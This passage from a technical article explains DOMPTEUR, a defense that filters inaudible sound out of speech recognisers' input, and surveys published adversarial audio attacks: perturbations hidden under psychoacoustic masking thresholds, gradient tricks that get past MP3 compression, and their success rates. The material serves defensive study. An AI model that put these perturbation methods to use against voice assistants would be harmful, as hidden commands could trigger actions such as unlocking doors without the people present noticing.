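# Psychoacoustic filtering: defending speech recognition by forcing adversarial perturbations to be audible

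## Speech recognition, the limits of hearing, and attacks that people do not notice

Psychoacoustic filtering defends speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text, against recordings that an attacker has doctored. A long-established result in psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, is that people miss a good deal of what a microphone picks up. The filter deletes these inaudible parts before the recogniser processes a recording, and the developers train the recogniser on recordings filtered the same way. An attacker who wants to change the transcript then has to make a change that people can hear. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built and tested a system of this kind in *DOMPTEUR*.

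The defense responds to a kind of attack that two research groups published in 2019. Their methods add a faint sound to a recording so that a recogniser transcribes a sentence the attacker chose, while listeners notice little or nothing. Understanding these attacks requires knowing what a recogniser computes from a sound and which sounds people can't hear.

### From sound to words

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) identifies the first machine that recognised speech as Radio Rex, a toy from the 1920s. Rex was a celluloid dog that sprang forward when acoustic energy at 500 Hz (vibrations per second) released its spring. The vowel in "Rex" has a strong resonance near 500 Hz, so the dog came when a child called it. It presumably also came for other sounds with enough energy at that frequency. Modern recognisers distinguish between sounds far better, but they too respond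 to measured quantities of sound, which need not match what a person hears.

A microphone records sound as a list of air pressure measurements. Recognisers commonly work with 16,000 measurements a second, enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. The recogniser turns this list into a spectrogram by cutting the recording into short overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and running a Fourier transform on every frame to compute how much of each frequency it contains. This procedure is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). The spectrogram is a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and each cell holds the strength of one frequency at one moment. A vowel appears as a few stacked horizontal bands, and the hiss of an "s" as a smear at high frequencies.

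The next steps vary between systems. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2019) describes the three stages of Kaldi, an open-source recogniser popular among researchers. The first stage computes the spectrogram and takes the logarithm of each cell. In the second, a neural network estimates the probability of each speech sound (or phone) in every frame. The third stage, the decoder, searches for the sequence of words that best fits these probabilities and also makes sense as language. "Beatles" and "beetles" sound alike, so the network's probabilities cannot distinguish them, but after "play the" the decoder will favour "Beatles". The same researchers partly reverse-engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo, and their results indicated that the device ran Kaldi.

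Other systems combine these stages in a single network that maps sound features directly to text, and some take raw pressure values as input instead of a fixed spectrogram.

Because the first stage takes a logarithm, an attacker can greatly alter the network's input with a change far too quiet for a person to notice. When a faint component grows from 1 unit to 10, its logarithm rises by as much as when a strong component grows from 1,000 to 10,000.

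Researchers measure how well a recogniser does by its word error rate (WER). They compare the output with a reference text and count the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divide by the number of words N in the reference:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \cdot \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A lower word error rate (WER) is better for the speaker. If someone says "play the Beatles" and the system outputs "play the beetles now", the transcript has one substitution and one insertion against three reference words, so the WER is 67%.

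For an attack, the reference is the sentence that the attacker wants transcribed, so a WER of 0% means complete success. A failed attack can score above 100%. For example, if the target has four words and the recogniser still transcribes the ten unrelated words that someone actually spoke, it makes four substitutions and six insertions, for a WER of 250%.

### What the ear misses

Sound levels are measured in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. Each increase of 10 dB multiplies the intensity by ten. The table in Merck Manuals' *Sound Levels* lists the faintest sound that people can hear at 0 dB, a whisper at 30 dB and normal conversation at 60 dB. Conversation is thus about a thousand times as intense as a whisper, although it doesn't sound a thousand times as loud. Decibels can also express the ratio between two signals, without reference to any absolute level.

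Zero on this scale is only a rough guide to what people can hear, because sensitivity varies with frequency. The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a person can hear a tone of a given frequency in silence. Human hearing is most sensitive between about 2,000 and 5,000 Hz, where some listeners detect tones even slightly below 0 dB. A 50 Hz mains hum has to reach roughly 40 dB before anyone notices it, and the threshold rises steeply again at the highest audible frequencies. A microphone can therefore pick up a 50 Hz hum with the energy of a whisper, even though a person in the room can't hear it.

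In most recordings, louder sounds raise the threshold for hearing quieter ones. This effect is called frequency masking, and the raised threshold is called the masking threshold. In a textbook example, a person in a silent house can just hear a cat scratching a post at 10 dB, but with a vacuum cleaner running, the scratching must reach 26 dB. Masking is strongest near the frequency of the louder sound and extends further to higher frequencies than to lower ones. A strong tone at 1,000 Hz easily masks a weak one at 1,100 Hz, but a weak tone at 5,000 Hz may remain audible.

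Masking also works over short periods. After a door slams, people briefly can't hear a faint click at a similar pitch, because the ear needs time to recover. Eisenhofer and colleagues estimate that recovery takes a few hundred milliseconds, while Lea Schönherr, explaining the effect to general readers in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019), spoke of a few milliseconds. Recovery is gradual, so any single figure is approximate. A loud sound can also mask a quiet one that comes just before it, though for a much shorter time.

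MP3 encoding relies on these limits of hearing. The encoder estimates the masking threshold for each moment of a song and uses little or no data for sounds below it, and few people mind the loss. But the estimate describes an average listener, while hearing varies between people and loses range with age. The threshold also depends on playback volume, which a digital file does not fix, so software has to assume one. Schönherr and colleagues, for instance, scaled each recording so that its strongest component was at 95 dB.

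### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. Researchers first studied the phenomenon in image classifiers around 2013. For speech, the attacker starts from an innocent recording *x*, the carrier, and adds a computed sound *δ*, the perturbation:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \text{ASR}(x') = y' \neq y$$

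Here ASR is the recogniser (automatic speech recognition), *y* is the correct transcript and *y′* is the transcript the recogniser produces. The carrier can be speech, music or birdsong.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong transcript. These attacks are fairly easy and often produce little more than spelling errors. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the transcript in advance. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a recording of "Play the Beatles" that a voice assistant transcribes as "Unlock the front door". The attacks discussed from here on are targeted.

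The perturbation comes out of the same machinery that trains neural networks. In training, a program measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer, works out in which direction to nudge each of the network's parameters to close the gap, and repeats. The attacker freezes the parameters and nudges the recording. After some hundreds of rounds the recording yields the attacker's sentence, and to a human ear it can still be the same recording. (Attacks that send commands by ultrasound, above 20,000 Hz, are a separate matter. They exploit a quirk of microphone electronics and need no weakness in the recogniser.)

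To compute such nudges, the attacker needs inside knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker has this knowledge, including the parameters, the training data and the details of any defense. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and read the transcripts. Eisenhofer and colleagues assume a white-box attacker because earlier work had shown that an attacker can build an approximate copy of a black-box system, compute the attack on the copy, and have it work on the original.

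An attacker may also know about a defense without adapting to it. Suppose a defender deletes everything above 7,000 Hz. An attacker who ignores this may place half of the perturbation above that limit and lose it. An adaptive attacker includes the deletion in the calculation and puts the whole perturbation below 7,000 Hz. The defender learns much only by testing against the adaptive attacker, and defenses for speech recognisers have a poor record in such tests. Eisenhofer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that other researchers had broken all the earlier proposals.

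### How strong a perturbation is

To compare attacks, researchers need a number for how much the attacker had to add. The usual choice is a signal-to-noise ratio, with the carrier as the signal and the perturbation as the noise. Eisenhofer and colleagues use the segmental version, SNRseg, which cuts the recording into K segments of 16 milliseconds (256 samples), takes the ratio in each, and averages the results in decibels:

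$$\text{SNRseg} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} 10 \log_{10} \frac{E_x(k)}{E_\delta(k)}$$

Here $E_x(k)$ is the energy of the carrier in segment *k*, the sum of its squared sample values, and $E_\delta(k)$ is the same sum for the perturbation.

A lower value means a stronger perturbation. At 20 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the carrier's energy, so with a 60 dB voice as the carrier it is at 40 dB, somewhat above a whisper. At 0 dB the two have equal energy. At −15 dB the perturbation has about 32 times the carrier's energy, which puts it at 75 dB for the same 60 dB voice.

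Averaging by segment changes the result. A recording might contain a loud vowel and a pause of equal length, with the same faint hiss over both. If the ratio is 30 dB in the vowel and −10 dB in the pause, the SNRseg is 10 dB. The ratio over the whole file is 27 dB, because the vowel contains nearly all the signal energy. The SNRseg reflects the hiss in the pause, where a listener would notice it.

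Neither version measures audibility, though, because both add up energy without regard to frequency. A perturbation masked by a loud vowel can get the same score as a 3,000 Hz tone with nothing to mask it. The distance measures that attack research took over from images have the same problem. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a paper on attacks that use language models, reports that researchers moved to limits based on masking because these measures correlate poorly with perceived audibility.

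### Hiding a perturbation under the carrier

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that an attacker could make a speech recogniser transcribe any recording as any chosen sentence, but people could hear the changes. Their method capped the largest change to any single sample, which tends to spread faint, even noise across the whole recording, with no speech to cover it during pauses.

Schönherr and colleagues replaced the uniform cap on the perturbation with a model of hearing. Their method, psychoacoustic hiding, uses the MP3 encoder's calculation to find where sound can be added rather than where data can be discarded. The attacker first searches for the alignment between the target sentence's speech sounds and the carrier that requires the least change to the recording. Then the attacker computes the carrier's masking threshold once, for every cell of the spectrogram. In each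 round of adjustment, a cell can change freely if its perturbation is well below the threshold, changes less if the perturbation is close to it, and stops changing once it reaches the limit. A ten-second recording took less than two minutes to process on an ordinary desktop processor.

The threshold constrained the attack tightly, so the researchers added a tolerance, a number of decibels by which the perturbation may exceed it. Stricter limits made the attack much less successful. With speech as the carrier and 500 rounds of adjustment, the WER against the attacker's sentence was 2.14% with no threshold, 36.43% with a tolerance of 20 dB, and 138.21% with a tolerance of 0 dB. More rounds made up for much of this. In an experiment with up to 5,000 rounds, the attack failed in only 2 of 100 speech recordings at a tolerance of 40 dB, and in 9 of 100 music recordings at 0 dB. The paper's figure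 of "up to 98%" success corresponds to the loosest of the three settings in that experiment.

Even the strictest setting left some of the added sound above the hearing threshold, because changing one cell of the spectrogram also changes its neighbours. By the researchers' own measure, the excess in speech carriers fell from 10.11 dB without the threshold to 3.05 dB with zero tolerance. Music was easier to hide in, and its excess fell from 4.92 to 2.02 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio would have ranked the settings misleadingly, since it was better at a tolerance of 20 dB (21.76 dB) than at zero (19.38 dB), although the stricter setting left less sound above the threshold. Despite the remaining excess, listeners did not make out the hidden commands.

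Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, reached the same end with a penalty. Their attacker minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{net}}(f(x+\delta),\, y) + \alpha \cdot \ell_{\theta}(x, \delta)$$

Here *f* is the recogniser and *y* is the target sentence. The first term is large when the recogniser outputs something other than *y*. The second is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the carrier's masking threshold, and is zero if the perturbation stays below the threshold everywhere. The weight *α* sets how much the second term counts. Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, so the attack runs in two stages. It first finds a small perturbation that fools the recogniser, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. It then removes the size limit and pushes the perturbation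 under the threshold, raising *α* when the attack still works and lowering it when the attack fails. The resulting perturbation can have a fair amount of energy, as long as the carrier masks it.

Qin and colleagues tried this on 1,000 audiobook clips with Lingvo, a recogniser built as a single neural network. Lingvo transcribed every altered clip as exactly the sentence the attacker chose. It was less accurate on the original clips, getting 58.6% of sentences entirely right, with a word error rate of 4.47%.

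Both groups worked under conditions that favour the attacker. They had full access to the recogniser, and they fed the files in directly, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone. When Qin and colleagues passed their hidden examples through simulated rooms with echoes, none of them worked. A version optimised to survive echoes succeeded about half the time, but listeners noticed it far more often.

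The method is still in use. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, used it to attack speech enhancement, the software that cleans up noisy speech in telephones and hearing aids, and changed what the speaker appeared to say in the cleaned-up audio. They computed the hearing threshold with code that the DOMPTEUR project had published for its filter, so the attack and the defense use the same estimate of human hearing. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack on a recent recogniser. The attack uses a masking term, and a portable loudspeaker plays the sound to a laptop's microphone.

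Schönherr and colleagues tested MP3 encoding as a defence against their own attack, reasoning that the encoder would strip out what people cannot hear. Encoding some of their adversarial examples damaged the hidden command, but the recogniser still did not recover the original sentence because it had never trained on such audio. They guessed that training it on MP3 files would only move the weakness into the audible part of the recording, not remove it. They described this as a shortcoming, but two years later Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues made moving the weakness into the audible range their goal.

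## The case for making attacks audible instead of impossible

Other researchers had broken the earlier defenses, and a theoretical result by Adi Shamir and colleagues indicated that, under certain conditions, attackers can always find adversarial examples. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore accepted that some attacks would succeed and tried to ensure that people could hear them.

### An attacker with no limit on loudness

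Research on adversarial examples usually gives the attacker a budget. A defender of an image classifier might claim, for instance, that no attack works as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, express the idea as a worst case:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

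Here *D* measures how far the altered input *x′* is from the original *x*, and *L* measures how wrong the system's output is. The attacker picks the most damaging input within the budget, and the defender averages the damage over many originals. The guidelines treat some restriction as necessary because an unrestricted attacker could alter a picture until it showed something else. They also acknowledge that the usual budgets fit real threats poorly.

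Eisenhofer and colleagues drop the limit on perturbation size because a real attacker can play a loud sound. In the extreme case, the attacker can discard the carrier audio and play a recording of someone saying "Unlock the front door". A recogniser that rejected this recording would also have to reject the same words from the owner of the house. The researchers conclude that no defense can stop every attack without also restricting legitimate speech.

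The argument is sound, but it proves less than Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude from it. A plainly spoken command deceives nobody, because the recogniser interprets it the same way as a person in the room. But a wide range of noises between such a command and an inaudible perturbation can be heard and not understood, and the argument doesn't show that attacks in this range are unstoppable. They accepted these attacks because nobody had found a defense that held up.

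The rest of their threat model also favours the attacker, who mounts a targeted attack with white-box knowledge. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same rule, and point out that a defense that survives a white-box attacker also survives one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing has become the most common kind because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defense most accurately.

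The defender's claim, for any perturbation *δ* and any target sentence *y′* that differs from what the speaker said, is then:

$$\text{ASR}(x+\delta) = y' \;\Rightarrow\; \delta \text{ is audible}$$

Claiming that every successful attack is audible is logically the same as claiming that every inaudible perturbation fails. Human hearing sets the limit on the perturbations this claim covers, whereas other researchers would choose a number for *ε*. The defender must stop any perturbation that people can't hear, however much energy it has. A single successful attack that listeners fail to notice would refute the claim, so it meets the requirement from Carlini and colleagues that any defense be open to refutation.

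### Why a recogniser uses sounds that people cannot hear

The idea of deleting inaudible sound rests on a view of adversarial examples from image research. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attackers exploit patterns in the data that help a classifier get the right answer but mean nothing to people. They define a feature as any number *f(x)* that one can compute from an input. For a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

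$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees, by some margin *γ* > 0, after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

Useful features that fail this test are called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns them along with shapes and colours.

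To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs so that a trained network assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the collection looks mislabelled, so a picture of a dog may carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and 87.9% on a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection. Networks trained on the unaltered photographs reached 95.3% and 96.6%. Since the visible content had almost nothing to do with the labels, the new network must have learned mostly from patterns that people don't see.

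A companion experiment comes closer to what a psychoacoustic filter does. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training photographs so that they contained, as far as possible, only the features that an attack-resistant network relied on. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted attacks well. They concluded that robust systems would need "human priors", meaning assumptions about human perception, such as a model of hearing, that developers build into the training.

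Eisenhofer and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in audio. When they gave an unmodified Kaldi speech with the inaudible parts removed, its WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, which suggests that Kaldi had been using those parts. Some of the rise may have occurred because networks generally do worse on kinds of audio they weren't trained on.

The parallel with images has limits. Ilyas and colleagues note that their findings do not rule out other sources of adversarial examples, and that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that do not depend on non-robust features. Non-robust features may also be audible. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some of the small patterns networks exploit in images are entangled with the robust features people recognise. If the same holds for speech, a recogniser may depend on a fragile detail in the audible part of a vowel, and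 a filter that removes only inaudible sound would leave that detail in place.

### Destroying perturbations and confining them

Earlier defenders also used the limits of hearing, but they hoped that compression would remove the perturbation and restore the correct transcript. In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) presented a tool that lets users attack a recording, compress it, and compare the transcripts. They made five adversarial examples from each of 100 clips in Mozilla's Common Voice collection and ran them through Mozilla's open-source version of the DeepSpeech recogniser. The attack succeeded 92.45% of the time without compression, but never after compression with MP3 or AMR, a speech-encoding format.

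Compression removed the attacker's sentence but left most of the words wrong. DeepSpeech had a WER of 36.9% on the untouched clips, compared with 78.0% on the attacked clips after MP3 encoding and 66.6% after AMR.

The bigger weakness is that Das and colleagues tested only attackers who ignored the compression, because an adaptive attack was "prohibitively slow and often does not converge". Slowness is a poor reason to skip that test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that a defense is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Failure to converge would be a better reason, but the paper that supplied the attack for ADAGIO also describes a way around MP3 compression on the same recogniser.

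MP3 encoding is hard for an attacker to account for because the encoder rounds numbers off, and rounding gives no usable information about which way to adjust the recording. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compressed the recording at every step and then calculated the adjustment as if the encoder had changed nothing. Individual adjustments were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out, and DeepSpeech transcribed the compressed recording as the attacker's sentence.

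Carlini and Wagner's workaround for MP3 compression made the perturbation about 15 dB stronger. In their basic attack, the perturbation's peak was on average 31 dB below the carrier's, or roughly a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Adding 15 dB would raise that to about a sixth. They ran no listening test, so whether people would notice the difference is unknown. MP3 compression failed to destroy the perturbations, but a defender who wanted attacks to become louder could have counted the 15 dB as progress.

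Both results predate the current standard for testing. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attackers of very limited use. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, likewise rejects a fixed perturbation and a fixed defense as grounds for claiming robustness against informed attackers. Compression has also proved unreliable for removing perturbations. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes audio puzzles that use adversarial perturbations to keep out automated programs. In its tests, MP3 and three other compression formats all failed to remove the perturbations.

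Eisenhofer and colleagues want to confine perturbations to the audible range. They compare this to reducing a computer system's attack surface by shutting down unneeded services. They also train the recogniser on filtered speech and present this as what separates their work from earlier research, but Andronic and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, had already trained recognisers on MP3 files at three levels of compression. Andronic and colleagues compressed the adversarial examples after computing them and measured how much of the original transcript returned, whereas Eisenhofer and colleagues let the attacker include the filter in the calculation and examined how the attack sounded.

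The filter confines adversarial perturbations to audible sound, because whatever it deletes never reaches the network. Training on filtered speech keeps the recogniser accurate on what remains.

### Five premises

For the filter to protect anyone, five things have to be true:

1. The software's estimate of what people can hear matches what they do hear.
2. The filter leaves the attacker no inaudible way to change the transcript.
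3. The recogniser still transcribes ordinary speech well.
4. Someone is listening when the recording plays.
5. A listener who hears the change becomes suspicious.

Overestimating the hearing threshold is safer than underestimating it. If the hearing model sets the threshold too high, the filter deletes sounds that people can hear, which reduces accuracy but doesn't help the attacker. If the threshold is too low, the filter keeps sounds that people can't hear, and the attacker can use them. An estimate that suits an attentive young listener in a quiet room will be too low for an older person in a noisy kitchen. Eisenhofer and colleagues deliberately err on the high side by adding a filter margin of Φ decibels to the threshold. Only listening tests can check the estimate, because a calculation based on the hearing model will repeat the model's mistakes.

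Even with a perfect hearing model, the filter could let inaudible perturbations through. It keeps or deletes whole cells of the spectrogram, so a cell that holds part of a loud vowel passes through with whatever the attacker has added to it, and people may not notice a slight change in the strength of a loud sound. Adaptive attack experiments can test for this gap by searching for the quietest perturbation that still works, then using listening tests to see whether people notice it. Such experiments can reveal a gap but can't prove that none exists, because the defender needs every possible attack to fail and researchers can only try some of them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

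The argument needs the accuracy premise because a recogniser that never output a word would satisfy the security claim. Measuring word error rates on ordinary recordings tests this premise.

Making an attack audible helps only if someone is there to hear it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined an attack on a voice assistant through a voicemail or a television advertisement. Hiding the command matters only if a person is within earshot and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. A spoken confirmation would reveal the attack, however quiet the perturbation was. If nobody is within earshot, the attacker can play the command in a normal voice, and the filter does not help. Files that software transcribes and nobody plays have no listener either. Because the presence of a listener depends on the situation,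 evidence for it has to come from demonstrations in realistic settings and from how people use the systems, not from laboratory measurements of the filter.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguished between attackers who need input that is indistinguishable from an original and attackers who only need input that doesn't arouse suspicion. They found no compelling real case of the first kind. If they are right, forcing a perturbation to be audible may not hinder attackers much, since people hear and ignore a great deal of noise. Gilmer and colleagues left open how much more suspicious a short burst of unintelligible noise is than a nearly perfect copy of a clean recording.

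The usual listening test doesn't measure whether an attack would make listeners suspicious. In a MUSHRA test, people rate several versions of a sound from 0 to 100 with the original available for comparison. Schönherr and colleagues pointed out that the victim of a real attack normally doesn't know the original. Measuring suspicion would require testing people who hear the recordings without expecting an attack.

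### From audible noise to audible words

Eisenhofer and colleagues regard their system as a first step towards a stricter goal, which they call forcing semantics into adversarial examples. An attacker would have to change the recording so much that people hear the attacker's sentence in it, such as "unlock the front door", rather than a strange noise. The recogniser would then be correct, because its transcript would match what people hear. The attacker could only play the command openly, which no defense can prevent.

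Making a perturbation audible does not make the hidden command intelligible, because a sound can be loud and still carry no meaning for people. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to type out what they heard in recordings, using headphones in a soundproofed room and replaying each clip as often as they liked. Measured against the words actually spoken, the listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for untouched recordings and 12.61% for adversarial examples. Some clips contained only the perturbation, without the carrier, and none of the listeners recognised any speech in them, so removing the carrier did not reveal the hidden command. These attacks targeted a recogniser without a filter. A filter may force the attacker to use much more sound, but it does not require that sound to resemble speech.

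Some black-box attacks come closer to the defender's goal of audible perturbations. These attackers can't compute their perturbations directly, so they tend to change the recording more heavily. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention cases in which people can make out the hidden command once they are told about it.

Reaching the goal in general would probably take more than deleting inaudible sound. The recogniser would also have to rely on the same cues as people within the audible range. A model of hearing describes which sounds people detect, but not how they turn them into words. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this to future research. Their listening test asked people to rate sound quality rather than transcribe what they heard, so it could not measure how close their system comes to the goal.

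## How psychoacoustic and band-pass filtering work

DOMPTEUR adds two filters in front of the neural network in the speech recogniser Kaldi and trains the network only on filtered speech. It converts a recording into a spectrogram and estimates, for each cell, the level below which people hear nothing. The psychoacoustic filter sets cells at or below this level to zero, and the band-pass filter then sets the lowest and highest frequencies to zero. The network computes its probabilities from the filtered spectrogram.

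### Putting the spectrogram on a decibel scale

The Fourier transform gives a complex number for each cell. Its absolute value is the strength of that frequency at that moment. To compare strengths with hearing thresholds, the software must convert them to decibels on a scale tied to human hearing. Eisenhofer and colleagues take their thresholds from the hearing model in MPEG-1, the standard that also defines MP3, but do not print its formulas. Qin and colleagues print a full set of similar formulas for their attack, so the calculation is easiest to follow there.

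They first compute the power in each cell. Here *s(k)* is the Fourier value at frequency number *k* and *N* is the number of samples in a frame (2,048 in their case):

$$p(k) = 10 \log_{10} \left| \frac{s(k)}{N} \right|^2$$

Then they shift all the levels by the same amount, so that the loudest component lands at 96 dB:

$$\bar{p}(k) = 96 - \max_k p(k) + p(k)$$

The 96 dB figure is roughly the range between the smallest and largest values that a 16-bit recording can store. It is a convention rather than a sound level measured in a room.

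Papers differ on what "loudest" refers to. As printed, Qin and colleagues' formula takes the maximum within one frame, which would scale background hiss in a pause up to the same level as loud speech. Schönherr and colleagues scale by the loudest cell of the whole recording, as does *VenoMave* (2020), a paper on corrupting a recogniser's training data that uses the same MPEG-1 thresholds. This keeps pauses quiet, but a voice assistant that transcribes while someone is still talking would have to guess the maximum because it doesn't yet have the whole recording.

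### Computing the threshold

The threshold in quiet comes from a curve fitted to hearing tests. With the frequency *f* in thousands of hertz, it is:

$$Q(f) = 3.64 f^{-0.8} - 6.5\, e^{-0.6 (f - 3.3)^2} + 0.001 f^4$$

The formula gives 40 dB at 50 Hz and about −5 dB near 3,300 Hz.

Masking depends on how far apart two sounds are, and the ear does not measure that distance in hertz. Psychoacousticians use the Bark scale, which divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands:

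$$b(f) = 13 \arctan(0.76 f) + 3.5 \arctan\left( (f/7.5)^2 \right)$$

One Bark covers about 160 Hz near 1,000 Hz and about 860 Hz near 5,000 Hz. Two high notes must therefore be much further apart in hertz than two low notes to avoid interfering with each other.

Next the software picks out the maskers, the components loud enough to hide others. A masker has to be a local peak in the spectrum, lie above the threshold in quiet, and be the strongest component within half a Bark. Qin and colleagues also add the power of the two neighbouring cells to each masker's level. A masker at frequency *i* then produces this threshold at frequency *j*:

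$$T(i,j) = \bar{p}(i) - 6.025 - 0.275\, b_i + SF(i,j)$$

The spreading function *SF* describes how masking fades with the distance $\Delta = b_j - b_i$:

$$SF(i,j) = \begin{cases} 27\, \Delta & \text{if } \Delta \leq 0 \\ \left( -27 + 0.37 \max(\bar{p}(i) - 40,\, 0) \right) \Delta & \text{if } \Delta > 0 \end{cases}$$

Below the masker, the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark. Above it, the threshold falls more slowly, and more slowly still for louder maskers. Finally, the software adds the powers of all the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet:

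$$\theta(j) = 10 \log_{10} \left( 10^{Q(j)/10} + \sum_i 10^{T(i,j)/10} \right)$$

Take a frame that contains a tone at 1,000 Hz and 80 dB. On the Bark scale, 1,000 Hz is 8.51 and 1,200 Hz is 9.70, a distance of 1.19 Bark. The slope above an 80 dB masker is −27 + 0.37 × 40 = −12.2 dB per Bark, so masking fades by 14.5 dB over that distance. The fixed terms take off another 8.4 dB:

$$80 - 8.4 - 14.5 = 57.1 \text{ dB}$$

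The threshold in quiet at 1,200 Hz is under 3 dB and adds practically nothing to the masking threshold. A listener should therefore miss a 50 dB component at 1,200 Hz but would hear one at 800 Hz, where the threshold is only about 35 dB.

Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, although noisy sounds such as "s" mask more strongly. They therefore underestimate masking, which helps an attacker stay inaudible but would make a defender's filter keep some sounds that people cannot hear.

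*Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024) applies these principles to newer recognisers with a filter called FreqMask. FreqMask treats every cell as a masker instead of selecting peaks, and sets a cell to zero if its level is below the resulting threshold. The paper's printed formulas are unreliable, however. The signs in the spreading function make the threshold rise with distance from the masker, so the 80 dB tone would produce a threshold of about 87 dB at 1,200 Hz. The Bark formula also lacks the square in its last term. These look like slips in the paper, and the software may well be correct.

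### The mask and the filter margin

With a level *L* and a hearing threshold *H* for every frame *n* and frequency *k*, both in decibels, DOMPTEUR computes a mask of zeros and ones:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L(n,k) \leq H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then multiplies the spectrogram *S* by the mask, cell by cell:

$$T(n,k) = S(n,k) \cdot M(n,k)$$

A cell either passes unchanged or becomes zero. The logarithm that follows made faint components count for so much in ordinary recognisers, and it now has no faint components to magnify. (Zero has no logarithm, so an implementation has to substitute some small floor value.)

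The filter margin Φ sets how much sound the filter removes. At Φ = 0 it removes everything at or below the estimated threshold. A negative margin lets some inaudible sound through, and a positive margin also removes sound just above the threshold. Because decibels are logarithmic, a margin of 6 dB doubles the amplitude a component needs to pass the filter, and 12 dB quadruples it.

Suppose the frame with the 80 dB tone also contains a 62 dB component at 1,200 Hz. At Φ = 0 the threshold is 57.1 dB, so the filter keeps the component. At Φ = 6 the threshold is 63.1 dB, so the filter deletes it. The details of the calculation can move the threshold by a few decibels. If the component also counts as a masker, and each masker absorbs the power of its neighbours, the threshold at Φ = 0 rises to about 61 dB. The filter still keeps the 62 dB component at Φ = 0 and deletes it at Φ = 6, but whether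 it keeps a 60 dB component at Φ = 0 depends on the calculation.

Attackers also offset the hearing threshold. Schönherr and colleagues let their perturbations exceed it by a tolerance, and *VenoMave* has a similar allowance because the thresholds alone leave little room for a perturbation. A defender who raises the threshold by Φ removes the first Φ decibels of that allowance, provided both sides estimate the threshold the same way.

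The size of Φ is harder to interpret than the equation suggests. By Qin and colleagues' formulas, the tone at 1,000 Hz produces a threshold of 71.6 dB at its own frequency, 8.4 dB below its level, so a Φ above 8.4 dB would delete the tone itself. This gap between a masker and its own threshold grows with frequency but stays under 12 dB up to 8,000 Hz, so at Φ = 12 the filter would delete every masker in the recording, including the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. Yet Eisenhofer and colleagues trained recognisers with Φ up to 14 dB, and at that setting the system still made fewer than 8 errors per 100 words, so loud speech components must have survived.

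DOMPTEUR's thresholds therefore probably lie further below the loud components than Qin and colleagues' formulas would place them. MPEG-1 offers more than one hearing model, and the version Schönherr and colleagues describe works with whole bands of frequencies instead of single peaks. Setting the loudest component at 95 or 96 dB changes too little to explain the difference. The DOMPTEUR paper does not explain how it scales *H*, and the notes that Eisenhofer and colleagues published with their software refer readers to the code for the conversion. Until the scale is known, Φ = 12 is best read as removing much more than Φ = 6, but not necessarily everything up to 12 dB above what a person can hear.

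The software also computes *H* from the recording it receives, which already contains any perturbation. An attacker who adds a loud sound raises the threshold around it and causes the filter to delete nearby parts of the original speech. This gives the attacker some control over the mask. It does not contradict the defender's claim, because people would hear the added sound.

### The band-pass filter

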